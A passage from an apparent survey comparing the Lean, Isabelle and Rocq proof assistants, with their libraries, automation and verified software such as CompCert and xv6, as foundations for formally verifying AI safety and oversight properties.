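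Mathlib also defines stopping times, which are random moments that someone can recognize from the information available so far, such as the moment when an overseer shuts an agent down. When the community wrote its guide, a stopping time measured in whole steps had to be finite, so the definition could not describe a shutdown that might never happen.

Researchers working in continuous time have more left to build. In *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean*, Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues (2025) constructed Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement. Mathlib had a solid theory of measures when they started but lacked the multivariate normal distribution, so they had to add that and several major theorems first. They left for later the proofs that Brownian motion is a martingale and that it starts afresh at any stopping time. In December 2025 they were still moving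 their code into Mathlib.

Mathlib has no game theory, according to Kim Morrison's note on Lean's *Nash equilibrium existence theorem* page, which is part of a set of open challenges for AI provers. The theorem says that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies, possibly random, where no player can gain by changing only their own. Four AI systems proved it between 25 May and 2 June 2026. Solving a challenge doesn't automatically add the proof to Mathlib, but it suggests that formalizing the missing theory is feasible.

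*Game Theory in Lean4* is another substantial, separate library. Its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists games with incomplete information, repeated games, auctions and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two more libraries, both called *EconCSLib*, appeared in the same week in June 2026. Bei, Ma and colleagues (2026) present a general library for computational economics, and Garg (2026) organizes his around research papers. Garg has a language model write the Lean code, and people check that the formal statements match the papers. Someone who wants to combine results from these libraries may find that they define "game" differently.

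The work on self-modifying agents in the previous section needs provability logic, the study of what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) proves both of Gödel's theorems in Lean, along with Solovay's theorem about GL, a logic whose central axiom is Löb's theorem. Solovay's theorem shows that GL captures exactly the general laws of provability that ordinary arithmetic can prove. A researcher could use it to move between short, machine-checkable arguments in GL and claims about real formal systems. Mathlib does not include this material, but Reservoir's *Foundation* page lists a separate logic library that has the incompleteness theorems.

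Mathlib's *Computability theory and the halting problem* page covers the undecidability of halting and Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide any non-trivial property of what other programs compute. This limits any plan to test arbitrary AI code for safety. Mathlib had only half of the proof that Turing machines and recursive functions compute the same things, according to Lean's *General recursive equals Turing computable* page. AI provers supplied the missing half in June 2026 as a solution to a challenge. The classes P, NP and PSPACE, which sort problems by the time or memory they need, are in another library on Reservoir.

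A Mathlib definition can be wrong even after human review. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), Edwin Park reported that the library's definition of Turing degree, a measure of how uncomputable a problem is, was wrong because it allowed oracles that sometimes give no answer. All the theorems that used this definition were still valid, but they were about a different concept.

### CSLib

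A newer library, CSLib, aims to do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics. Lean's creator and researchers at Amazon, Google DeepMind and Stanford helped write its white paper. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes Lean's existing stock of computer science as quite limited. The library is meant to fill this gap and also to support proofs about everyday code, through a planned intermediate language called Boole.

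CSLib already defines labelled transition systems, which describe a system by its states and the labelled steps between them. In a model of an agent, the labels could be its actions. The library also defines bisimulation, a relation between two states in which each can match every step of the other, and the states they reach are also related. A project could use these definitions to prove that a simplified model of a sandbox allows the same behaviour as a detailed one, and then do its safety proofs on the simpler model.

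The white paper also shows how to measure an algorithm's running time by counting operations. Each result comes with a count, and the programmer marks the operations that should add to it. For merge sort, a standard sorting algorithm, the theorem bounds the number of comparisons for a list of n items by n · log₂ n, with the logarithm rounded up. A list of 1,000 items therefore needs at most 10,000 comparisons. If the programmer forgets a mark, the algorithm looks faster than it is. The method also can't prove that no faster algorithm exists, so it doesn't help show that no efficient attacker can defeat a safeguard.

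Barrett and colleagues knew of only one earlier systematic treatment in Lean of the resources algorithms use. It covered computations with random oracles and is apparently the debate proof. *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (2026) describes CSLib as growing rapidly and introduces its first common abstractions, including ways to define how programs run step by step. Much of what the white paper describes is still planned, so researchers should check that the repository has the definitions they need before relying on CSLib.

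### Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest development built on Mathlib so far is a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude model completed it in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the agents used about six billion output tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had started a community project to formalize the same theorem, and people expected it to take years.

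Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a companion document, explains that the agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects, including Buzzard's. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a shared record of how the theorems depended on each other, so that many agents could work on separate parts.

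The result is good evidence that a missing theorem is no longer a strong reason for a safety project to avoid Mathlib. If AI can build this much number theory on top of the library, it can probably fill a gap in its probability theory. The result is weaker evidence for choosing Lean over Isabelle or Rocq, because nobody ran the same experiment in either of them. Hales also describes an AI formalization of 130,000 lines of topology, done in two weeks in a different proof assistant.

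Fermat's theorem is also unusually simple to state, since it needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. Mathlib already contained the statement, so a program could confirm that the version in the proof matched it. Mathlib has no reference statement for a theorem about keeping an agent under human control.

The finished proof is also hard to reuse. Anthropic says it is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile it, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He still concluded that AI formalizations are now "robust enough to be built upon", because the proof has many layers, with later ones relying on earlier ones. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

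A smaller project may be a better model for a safety team. Taylor describes how his colleague David Muñoz-Lahoz used AI to build a Lean library for Banach lattices, a specialized branch of analysis. Within two months it contained the core theory, and he began teaching others in the field to contribute. He aimed to build a high-quality library that others could reuse, rather than to prove one theorem as quickly as possible.

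### Missing definitions and unreviewed libraries

When Mathlib lacks a definition that a theorem needs, a project has to write it before it can state the theorem. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's Xena blog, gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry. A proposed Lean statement of the conjecture relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib doesn't yet define some of the concepts in it. Anyone checking whether the statement is right has to read the relevant definitions in those lines.

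AI can write such code faster than people can read it. In Tau Ceti, a library built on Mathlib, people set the goals while AI systems write and review the code, according to the Lean website. The company Axiom used Tau Ceti for a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to thousands of pages. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, and about 5,600 of those contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the most difficult definitions.

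He thinks the best evidence that those definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. Mathematicians already believed the classification, and a wrong definition would probably have made it false and so unprovable. This reasoning carries over poorly to AI safety, because nobody knows in advance whether a new theorem about oversight is true, and a mistaken definition could make it easier to prove. For example, a definition of "harm" that no action satisfies would make every agent provably harmless. A safety team that lets AI write its definitions should therefore keep them short enough for a person to read in full, even if the proofs run to millions of lines.

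### Keeping up with new versions

Lean's developers release a new version every month, and Mathlib changes continually. When contributors rename a theorem, the old name normally keeps working for several months but triggers a warning. Other changes can break a project outright. Baanen and colleagues note that if keeping up becomes too much work, a team may no longer be able to contribute its results to Mathlib.

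The most disruptive upgrade was the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which are effectively different languages. Volunteers, helped by an automatic tool, translated about a million lines of Mathlib in ten months and left more than 5,000 notes on places where the translation was unsatisfactory. About 1,500 remained in August 2025.

Smaller version mismatches still cause delays. The game theory library's optional package on computational complexity had complete proofs but could not have a stable release because a dependency required features from a newer Mathlib. Reservoir's entry *Basic Probability Formalization in Lean*, for a package about planning by dynamic programming, shows that the same code fails to build on a test release of one Lean version but builds on a later release of that version.

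de Moura (2026), in *The State of Lean*, promised that 2026 would be the last year of significant changes to the language and its standard library. He did not make the same promise for Mathlib, whose contributors run it separately. A team can also avoid upgrades by staying on one version of both. That works well for a proof that accompanies a single paper, but it cuts a long-running project off from new results.

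### Following the crowd

Another reason to choose Lean is that its use is growing. De Moura reported in January 2026 that more than 50 university courses used it, and that over 90,000 users had installed its main editing extension since the start of 2024. More than 900 new Lean repositories appeared in the last quarter of 2025, 32% more than in the quarter before. De Moura created Lean, so he has an interest in these numbers, and the installations include people who tried it only once. But outside donors and investors have also funded Lean and work that uses it. Alex Gerko, who founded a trading firm, gave $10 million in 2025, half of it for Mathlib. In 2026 the startup &Truth raised $70 million for software verification with Lean.

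The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* argues that popularity makes Lean more useful, because every lemma one person adds saves later users from proving it. The foundation helps fund Lean, but the Markov example supports the point. The article also explains that the Lean Focused Research Organization, the nonprofit that has developed Lean since 2023, will disband after five years and hand over to a permanent foundation. A project that expects to run into the 2030s has to assume that the handover goes well.

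Paulson dislikes the pressure that comes with Lean's popularity. He has heard that researchers who propose to formalize mathematics must now explain why they aren't using Lean, and he complains of "cultism, insularity and conformity". He argues that the field advanced because people tried different approaches. For example, by 1977 a researcher had used AUTOMATH to construct the complex numbers from pure logic. Robert Boyer and J Moore built a system for proving facts about programs, and engineers now use its current version mainly to verify hardware.

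Paulson nevertheless calls Lean a great language with good tools and a large library, and says that people should "of course" use it if their colleagues do, they know it well and its libraries contain the results they need. His objection applies to people who are free to choose. These include many safety researchers, who have no existing Lean code and few colleagues who know any proof assistant. Mathlib has enough to prove a theorem about random events in discrete time, but a theorem about competing agents would depend on newer libraries that Mathlib's reviewers have not approved.

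## What do Isabelle's Sledgehammer and Archive of Formal Proofs add?

Paulson lists automation first among his reasons for choosing Isabelle, and claims that "there is nothing comparable to sledgehammer". Sledgehammer sends a goal to external automatic provers and turns their answer into a proof that Isabelle's kernel accepts. Isabelle users can also build on the Archive of Formal Proofs, whose maintainers keep old proofs working with new versions of Isabelle.

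Sledgehammer began in the early 2000s, when automatic provers had become powerful but unfashionable. Paulson (2022) recalls in *Sledgehammer* that they looked like "a solution without a problem". They could prove far more than Isabelle's own tactics, and Paulson and colleagues wanted to let users run them with a mouse click.

### One goal, four steps

The official guide by Blanchette, Desharnais and colleagues (2025), *Hammering Away*, starts with a lemma stating that if two one-element lists are equal, so are their elements:

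```isabelle
lemma "[a] = [b] ⟹ a = b"
  sledgehammer
```

Sledgehammer first selects facts that might help, because Isabelle has thousands loaded and sending them all would overwhelm the provers. One filter scores each fact by the constants it shares with the goal, giving more weight to unusual ones, and then looks for facts related to those it has already picked. Another filter learns from the facts that earlier proofs used. By default, Sledgehammer combines the two and passes on about 50 to 1,000 facts, depending on the prover. Here `[a]` is shorthand for `a # []`, the element `a` attached to an empty list, so facts about `#` score well. One such fact is that two lists built with `#` are equal exactly when their first elements are equal and their remainders are equal.

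The second step translates the goal and the selected facts into a simpler logic. Many provers work in first-order logic, where variables stand for objects but not for functions. They search for contradictions, so Sledgehammer also negates the goal. Leaving out the types, the example becomes:

```
fact:          if cons(x, xs) = cons(y, ys) then x = y
assumption:    cons(a, nil) = cons(b, nil)
negated goal:  a ≠ b
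```

In the third step, several provers work on the problem in parallel, normally for up to 30 seconds. A prover can set x to a, y to b and both remainders to nil, so that the fact gives a = b, which contradicts the negated goal. In the guide's sample run, four provers (E, CVC4, Z3 and Vampire) each found a proof.

Isabelle does not accept these provers' proofs directly, so the last step rebuilds the proof. Sledgehammer takes the facts a prover used, tries to drop the unnecessary ones, and looks for a tactic that can prove the goal from the rest. Often this is `metis`, a small prover inside Isabelle that sends each inference through the kernel. In this example, `simp` already includes the fact about `#`, so Sledgehammer suggests `by simp`, which takes less than a millisecond. The user clicks the suggestion to insert it. *Sledgehammering Without ATPs* describes a case of more typical size,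 in which Sledgehammer sends 1,024 facts to E, E's proof uses three of them, and a single `simp` command with two proves the goal.

Rebuilding the proof also protects against translation mistakes, because the kernel would reject a proof that relied on one. For example, some translations omit types to save time. The fact that any two elements of a one-element type are equal could then become "any two things are equal", from which a prover can derive anything.

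Sledgehammer works best on short proofs that combine a few existing lemmas. *Magnushammer* (2023) identifies fact selection as its main bottleneck, because provers often fail when given too few or too many facts. *HybridProver* (2025) notes that Sledgehammer handles induction poorly, so users normally choose the induction themselves and run Sledgehammer on the cases.

The provers occasionally find that the background facts contradict one another. This could be useful in safety work, since a project that accidentally made contradictory assumptions about an overseer could prove any theorem about it. The assumptions may still contain a contradiction even if a search doesn't find one.

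### Why dependent types make this harder

Higher-order logic is close to the logics that the external provers accept. E and Zipperposition can handle forms of it directly. For a first-order prover, Sledgehammer can treat a function as an object and write `app(f, x)` for "f applied to x".

Dependent types take more work to translate for an automatic prover. An Isabelle fact about the length of a list translates into an ordinary equation. If a Lean user puts the length into the list's type, the translator has to extract it, because the prover's language has no such types. In *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025) list such features among the common reasons their hammer fails.

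Definitional equality causes another problem. When Lean confirms an equality by computation, the finished proof may not mention the definitions involved, but an external prover needs them as facts. Zhu and colleagues therefore collected these definitions separately when they trained their hammer to choose lemmas.

The obstacle is smaller for Lean code that uses simple types, such as the guard in the first section.

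### Hammers for Rocq and Lean

CoqHammer follows the same four steps for Rocq, with its own tactics for rebuilding proofs. Zhu and colleagues built LeanHammer, the first general-purpose hammer for Lean. A small language model picks the lemmas that seem closest in meaning to the goal. A search tactic, Aesop, tries to apply them directly, and can also send a translated subgoal to Zipperposition. If Zipperposition finds a proof, a weaker prover inside Lean tries to prove the subgoal again using the same facts. A run takes 6.6 seconds on average.

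Lean also has `grind`, a built-in tactic that uses no external provers. It keeps track of which expressions are equal, so from a = b it derives f(a) = f(b). It applies lemmas to expressions that match their patterns and splits the problem into cases when necessary. It also has solvers for arithmetic and algebra. Unlike a hammer, `grind` depends on users or library authors to indicate which lemmas it should use and how.

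The order in which `grind` tries things can affect whether it finds a proof. In *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) found that a learned rule for guiding the search could help one proof and break another. They ended up using their additions only after the ordinary `grind` had failed. One of these additions proved five theorems on which `grind` had run out of time.

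The newest addition is *crush* (He, Zhang and Gupta, 2026), a Lean tactic that translates goals for SMT solvers, which are automatic provers with built-in methods for subjects such as arithmetic. Users can add translations for their own types, but `crush` does not check that these are right, so a user who simply trusts the solver's answer could accept a false result. Having `crush` rebuild the proof for Lean's kernel to check removes that risk.

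| Tool | Test set | Proved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer | Isabelle benchmarks with over 100,000 available facts | Up to 70% | 2016 figure, cited in *QED at Large* (2020) |
| CoqHammer | Rocq's standard library | 44.5% | 2018 figure, cited in *QED at Large* |
| LeanHammer, default settings | 500 Mathlib theorems kept out of training | 30.1% | Zhu and colleagues |
| LeanHammer, default settings | Six projects outside Mathlib | 20.7% on average | Zhu and colleagues |
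| `grind` | 754 goals, mainly from program verification | 85.0% | He and colleagues |
| `crush`, with kernel-checked proofs | The same 754 goals | 91.9% | He and colleagues |

These percentages do not rank the systems, because the goals differ. Researchers usually test a hammer on theorems from a finished library. *QED at Large* warns that the resulting success rates do not reflect work in progress, where people keep reformulating their goals.

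The 70% figure for Sledgehammer is also about ten years old. Böhme and Nipkow's earlier *Sledgehammer* (2010) tested it with three provers on 1,200 goals from seven Isabelle developments. *Seventeen Provers Under the Hammer* (Desharnais, Vukmirović and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise with 17 provers in order to compare them, and the data archive of the same name contains 5,000 problems for each class of test. The most recent large test, *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (2025), examined 3,373 calls in which an external prover had already found a proof, so it measures how well Isabelle rebuilds proofs and gives no overall success rate.

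When Zhu and colleagues gave LeanHammer exactly the lemmas that each human proof had used, it proved only 43.0% of the theorems, even counting a theorem as proved if any of four settings worked. Better lemma selection alone would therefore not be enough. The 20.7% figure is more relevant to a safety project with its own definitions, but the results behind it range from 0% on one analysis project to 38% on a logic library.

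`grind` and `crush` do much better because they were tested on different goals. A program verifier generates many routine goals, such as showing that an index stays within an array, and the program is correct if all of them hold. He and colleagues wrote one of the four test suites, which may favour their tool, but they did not tune `grind`, and it came second among the tactics that produce kernel-checked proofs. On another set of Lean problems about whole numbers, *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (2026) also ranks `grind` second, behind the hammer-like tool the paper introduces.

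Paulson's claim is probably still right for one common task, finding a short proof when the user doesn't know which library lemmas it needs. Zhu and colleagues, who built a rival, called Sledgehammer the "still most successful hammer in use today". The claim is doubtful for verifying programs. `crush` now proves most of the goals in its tests, and nobody appears to have run Sledgehammer on equivalent goals in Isabelle. A project that mainly wants to verify software would learn more by trying both tools on a few dozen of its own goals.

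### Language models that call Sledgehammer

Language models can plan a proof but may get individual steps wrong. Sledgehammer is good at single steps, though poor at planning, so in 2022 *Thor* let a model call it during a proof. The share of test problems from the Archive of Formal Proofs that the model solved rose from 39% to 57%.

*Towards Automating Blockchain Consensus Verification with IsabeLLM* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. A DeepSeek model writes a whole proof, Isabelle checks it, and Sledgehammer tries to repair the steps that fail. If Sledgehammer can't repair them, the error goes back to the model. The researchers chose Isabelle partly because it already had Sledgehammer. A later paper, *IsabeLLM* (2026), reports that the hardest part was getting the model to write valid Isabelle syntax.

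Sledgehammer can also finish proofs that another search method has failed to complete. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), a program explores many sequences of proof steps. If it runs out of time, it ranks the unfinished goals and sends the most promising to Sledgehammer. Sledgehammer alone was "far from satisfactory" on these systems software goals, but the search often reduced a goal to one that Sledgehammer could prove.

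More recent agents use Sledgehammer as one tool among several. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an agent works in an ordinary Isabelle editing session, where it can change files, look up facts, inspect unfinished goals and call Sledgehammer. It is unclear how much Sledgehammer helps when the model is strong. Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean without a hammer as good as Isabelle's. Sledgehammer should still help a team with a limited budget, because 30 seconds of computation may replace several attempts by a large model.

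### Are Isabelle proofs the easiest to read?

Makarius Wenzel added the proof language Isar to Isabelle in 1999, drawing heavily on an older system, Mizar. An Isar proof includes its intermediate claims, so a reader can follow the argument without running the proof.

As mentioned in the first section, a series of individually allowed actions might add up to harm. The following lemma gives a condition that rules this out. If every action leads from a safe state to a safe state, then running any list of actions from a safe state also ends in one.

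```isabelle
lemma run_safe:
  assumes start: "safe s"
    and step: "⋀t a. safe t ⟹ safe (upd t a)"
  shows "safe (foldl upd s acts)"
  using start
proof (induction acts arbitrary: s)
  case Nil
  then show ?case by simp
next
  case (Cons a acts)
  from Cons.prems have "safe (upd s a)" by (rule step)
  then have "safe (foldl upd (upd s a) acts)" by (rule Cons.IH)
  then show ?case by simp
qed
```

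`upd t a` is the state that results from taking action `a` in state `t`, and `foldl upd s acts` is the state after a whole list of actions. The proof is by induction on the list. In the `Nil` case, the list is empty and the state doesn't change. In the `Cons` case, the list has a first action `a` and a remainder, again named `acts`. `Cons.prems` is the assumption that `s` is safe, and `Cons.IH` is the assumption that the lemma holds for the remainder. The remainder starts from a new state, so `arbitrary: s` makes `Cons.IH` cover every starting state. `?case` stands for the goal of the current case.

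The two `have` lines contain the argument. The state after the first action is safe, so the state after the remaining actions is safe too. An Isabelle user could instead replace everything after `using start` with one line:

```isabelle
  by (induction acts arbitrary: s) (simp_all add: step)
```

This proof is as valid as the first, but it doesn't show the intermediate states. Isabelle therefore allows readable proofs but doesn't guarantee them. Lean users can write intermediate claims too, and Paulson acknowledges that Lean could be just as legible if they did so.

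His claim that Isabelle is the best choice for legibility is more convincing as a description of how people tend to write proofs in it. Sledgehammer encourages structured proofs, because a user can write a series of small claims and have it prove each one. *Thor* (2022) illustrates this with a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, in which a person writes the outline and Sledgehammer fills in every step. Paulson has also found Claude's Isabelle proofs readable, though too detailed, and easy to tidy with Sledgehammer. But this evidence consists of examples and users' impressions. A fair test would give readers proofs of the same theorems in all three systems and measure how well they understood them.

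Since the kernel checks the steps, readable proofs are most useful for finding out what a conclusion depends on. In `run_safe`, the reference to `step` shows where the proof uses the assumption that every action preserves safety. In a real system, that assumption would probably be the hardest to justify.

### The Archive of Formal Proofs

Tobias Nipkow and Gerwin Klein founded the Archive of Formal Proofs in 2004. According to its *Statistics*, the archive has 1,024 entries by 607 authors, with about 325,400 lemmas and 5.4 million lines. Its development version lists 1,042 entries and 5.5 million lines. Mathlib has about half as many lines but almost as many theorems. The archive's figures exclude the libraries that come with Isabelle, which had about 900,000 lines in 2025.

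An entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs resembles a journal article. It has authors, an abstract and one or more files of definitions and proofs, and it can build on other entries. The rules in *Entry Submission* forbid `sorry`, the command that skips a proof, and require authors to replace any call to Sledgehammer with the proof it found. They encourage structured Isar proofs but do not require them.

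Editors referee the entries, but the review is limited. According to *The Archive of Formal Proofs*, 2025 slides by Eberl, who is one of the editors, a single editor usually reviews an entry within a few days or weeks. The work need not be new or especially significant. It should formalize what its authors say it does, but the editors lack the time and expertise to guarantee that. An entry with "safe oversight" in its title would therefore need the same scrutiny of its definitions as any other formalization.

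This may become a bigger problem as output grows. Most of the 2026 entries on the front page of the Archive of Formal Proofs come from one team of three. One of these entries covers Nash equilibria for finite games, a subject that Mathlib lacked in May 2026.

The archive's main strength is maintenance. Authors must agree to maintain their entry or name someone who will, and Isabelle's developers help. Automatic tests run whenever someone changes Isabelle or the archive, and anyone who breaks an entry has to repair it, usually within two weeks. A new version of the archive accompanies each Isabelle release, about every nine months, and the old versions stay available. In his 2017 email *AFP statistics*, Tobias Nipkow estimated from memory that about half the lines in an entry change over time.

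Maintainers of projects outside the archive have to do this work themselves. Eberl reports that such projects soon stop working unless a company or a large research group supports them, and gives Jeremy Avigad's proof of the prime number theorem as an example. The seL4 proofs are also outside the archive, but an organization supports them.

However, the archive's entries do not form one coherent library. Most are not used by any other entry, and the most reused one, about positions in lists, supports only 26. General lemmas often stay in the entry whose author first needed them. Eberl gives the example of polynomials in several variables, whose theory is scattered over half a dozen entries that import one another but are mostly about something else. Later authors must then import unrelated material or prove the same lemmas again.

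If a team proves a theorem about an oversight protocol in 2026 and puts it in the archive, the whole development will probably still run on the current version of Isabelle in 2031. However, it may define "agent" or "policy" differently from other entries, and anyone combining their results would first have to prove that the definitions agree. If the team used Lean instead, its general lemmas could join Mathlib, which suits results that many people will build on, but somebody would have to keep updating the theorem about the protocol in the team's own repository. The archive is therefore a better fit for specialized results that should outlast their project.

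Because every Archive entry is maintained, a small improvement to Isabelle's basic libraries can break many old proofs that must then be repaired. Eberl thinks this may discourage innovation.

### Slow starts, desktop tools and a small team

Isabelle's tools are mostly designed for one person working in a desktop editor, mainly Isabelle/jEdit or a version of VSCode. Isabelle also has a server that other programs can use, but it checks whole files and has no command for running a single proof step or calling Sledgehammer. Several groups have written their own connections for AI agents. One group had to maintain a modified copy of an Isabelle component that works with only one Isabelle release.

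Ren and Li (2026), in *Isabelle Pool Server*, measured startup time and memory use on a machine with 32 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. Starting a session took 2 to 6 seconds, depending on the library, if Isabelle had already built that library. Building the main analysis library took six minutes. Each session used about 0.9 to 1.2 GB of memory, on top of roughly 4 GB for the service as a whole. When 32 sessions started at once, the typical wait rose to 156 seconds.

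Ren and Li's solution is to keep sessions running and lend them to different users. A running session is available in 2 milliseconds, and 32 sessions together checked about 53 blocks of proof per second. They cite a Lean service that checks about 20 whole proofs per second on 64 cores. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a block and a whole proof take different amounts of work, but Isabelle seems able to run fast enough for training AI models once it has started. Each Sledgehammer call adds a heavier load by starting several provers, so their service limits how many calls can run at once.

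Nagashima (2026), in *ProofStudio*, found the same difference in start-up time when he put five proof assistants on one website. He keeps copies of Isabelle running in advance but starts Lean and Rocq only on request. The comparison slightly favors Lean because his site loads it without Mathlib. For one researcher working on a few proofs, these delays hardly matter. Isabelle's website recommends 4 GB of memory for small experiments, 16 GB for large projects and 64 GB for the largest.

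Money and staff are a more serious concern. Paulson and Nipkow have retired. Eberl reported in 2025 that Nipkow's group in Munich, which houses the archive's test servers, would soon close. Wenzel, the main engineer, had no institution funding his work. About 15 active maintainers could change Isabelle's own libraries. Eberl suggested a non-profit, perhaps with money from companies that use Isabelle, but nobody had settled the details.

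Development has continued. *Release Candidates for Isabelle2026* (Wenzel, 2026) lists further improvements to Sledgehammer, and Ren and Li were already using Isabelle2026 for their measurements. If maintenance stopped, people could still check existing proofs with the matching version of Isabelle, since both are free to download and keep. But they would lose the regular updates, which are the main reason to put a long-lived result in the archive. A safety project that plans to rely on those updates should find out who now pays for the test servers.

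## What verified software can be built on in Rocq, and what do the others offer?

A proof about a program's source code is of little use if the compiler mistranslates the program or the operating system lets another program overwrite it. Verifying a compiler or an operating system takes far more work than verifying a small safety tool, so a project gains a lot from using ones that are already verified. Rocq has the longest record here, mainly because of CompCert, the C compiler that Xavier Leroy started at INRIA. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert among the first major successes in verifying large software.

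### How CompCert gets from C to assembly

A compiler rewrites a program in many small steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the compiled program behave wrongly even if the source code is correct. CompCert uses 21 such steps, called passes, to compile for x86-64 processors, and its developers proved each one correct. The passes take the program through a series of languages, each closer to machine code than the last.

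| Language | What CompCert has done by this point |
|---|---|
| Clight | Moved side effects out of expressions, which fixes the order of evaluation |
| C#minor | Replaced operations that depend on C's types, such as `+`, with specific ones |
| Cminor | Given stack space to variables that need a memory address |
| CminorSel | Chosen operations that the target processor offers |
| RTL | Turned each function into a graph of simple instructions and applied most optimizations |
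| LTL | Assigned variables to processor registers or stack slots |
| Linear | Laid the graph out as one sequence with jumps |
| Mach | Fixed the layout of each function's stack space |
| Asm | Produced assembly instructions |

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, set out the theorem that joins the separate proofs. In simplified form:

```
if    compile(p) = OK(a)
then  every observable behaviour of a is one that p allows
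```

Here `p` is the C program and `a` is the assembly program. The observable behaviour includes the program's input and output and whether it finishes. For each pass, the proof defines a relation between the states of two versions of the program, one from before the pass and one from after it. It then shows that the relation continues to hold as both versions run, and that they produce the same observable events. Each pass takes the previous pass's output language as its input language, so the results combine into a theorem about the whole chain of passes.

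The theorem does not guarantee that CompCert will accept a given program. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, just as a guard that always returned the fallback satisfied the specification in the first section. The theorem also guarantees nothing about running time.

A bigger gap concerns programs whose behaviour the C language leaves undefined. Suppose a project writes the guard from the first section in C, to filter what an AI agent may do. It numbers the possible actions from 0 to 63 and stores the allowed list as a 64-bit number, `mask`, with one bit for each action:

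```c
uint32_t shield(uint64_t mask, uint32_t fallback, uint32_t a) {
  return ((mask >> a) & 1) ? a : fallback;
}
```

`mask >> a` shifts the bit for action `a` to the last position, and `& 1` reads it. If the agent proposes action 64, the shift is undefined in C. Common 64-bit processors use only the lowest six bits of the shift distance, so they treat 64 as 0. If action 0 is on the list, the function may return 64 even though 64 is not on the list. CompCert's theorem still holds, because it doesn't cover what compiled code does after the source program has done something undefined. The programmer has to rule out undefined behavior separately. Here, testing `a < 64` before the shift is enough.

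The theorem does not cover every step of compilation. Unverified code first preprocesses and parses the C file and works out its types. After the verified steps, other unverified programs print the assembly, turn it into machine code and link it with libraries. The trusted computing base also includes Rocq's kernel, the formal definitions of C and assembly, and the tools that turn CompCert's Rocq source into a running program. The code that assigns variables to registers is unverified but does not have to be trusted, because a verified checker rejects any bad assignment.

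Experience suggests that CompCert's proof is worth having. In 2011, John Regehr's group at the University of Utah tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found bugs in all of them, including CompCert's unverified parts. After Leroy's team fixed the CompCert bugs, about six CPU-years of testing found no program that CompCert compiled wrongly.

The first verified version of CompCert had 42,000 lines of Rocq and took about three person-years over five years. The parts of the current version that Wang and colleagues ported to Lean have about 149,000 lines. CompCert is free for research and teaching, but commercial users have to buy a licence from AbsInt. INRIA also offers some files under an open-source licence, including the ones that define Clight.

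### What people have built on CompCert, and beside it

CompCert relates assembly to C code, but a project also has to prove that its C code does the right thing. That requires a program logic, a set of rules for deriving facts about what a program does. The Verified Software Toolchain (VST), from Andrew Appel's group at Princeton, is a program logic for C in Rocq. A user could state that if the fallback's bit in `mask` is set, the bit for whatever action `shield` returns is also set. VST includes a proof that its rules are correct for Clight, so anything a user proves with them also holds for the assembly that CompCert produces.

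VST uses separation logic, in which a function's specification names the memory the function may touch and the rules guarantee that all other memory stays the same. A user can therefore verify one function at a time without rechecking the rest of the program.

Wang and colleagues list several other areas of Rocq work that depend on CompCert's definitions, including concurrent programs on processors that reorder memory operations, separate compilation of a program's parts, automatic analysis of C code, and verified operating system kernels. The best-known of these kernels is CertiKOS, from Yale.

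Rocq also has a newer family of tools based on Iris, a separation logic for concurrent programs. Sammler (2023) developed two of them. RefinedC proves properties of C code largely automatically, and Islaris verifies assembly code using realistic models of Arm and RISC-V processors.

The most ambitious project in this family, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. The theorem is about the bytes that gcc, an unverified compiler, produced from xv6's C code, not the C code itself. If gcc had introduced an error that mattered, the proof would have failed, so nobody has to trust gcc.

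The system's 6,657 lines of C and assembly compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long. AI agents running Claude Code helped write it, and the whole effort took 102 days. The two researchers still did much of the design themselves, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official RISC-V model.

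One part of the theorem is close to what an AI developer might want from a sandbox. A user of xv6 can run an arbitrary, unverified program in a restricted mode. The program can print anything on the console, but it can't damage the kernel or change any files, apart from those already open when it started. The proof does not show that one process cannot read another's secrets, or that any process will ever make progress. It also holds only for the hardware model that Kaashoek and Zeldovich used, including its account of how processors share memory.

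### From fuzz tests to theorems

The largest software verification project in Rocq so far began with fuzz tests that other people had written. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. To fuzz a library, programmers write entry points, short programs that take a string of bytes and pass it to the library. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests for many open-source libraries.

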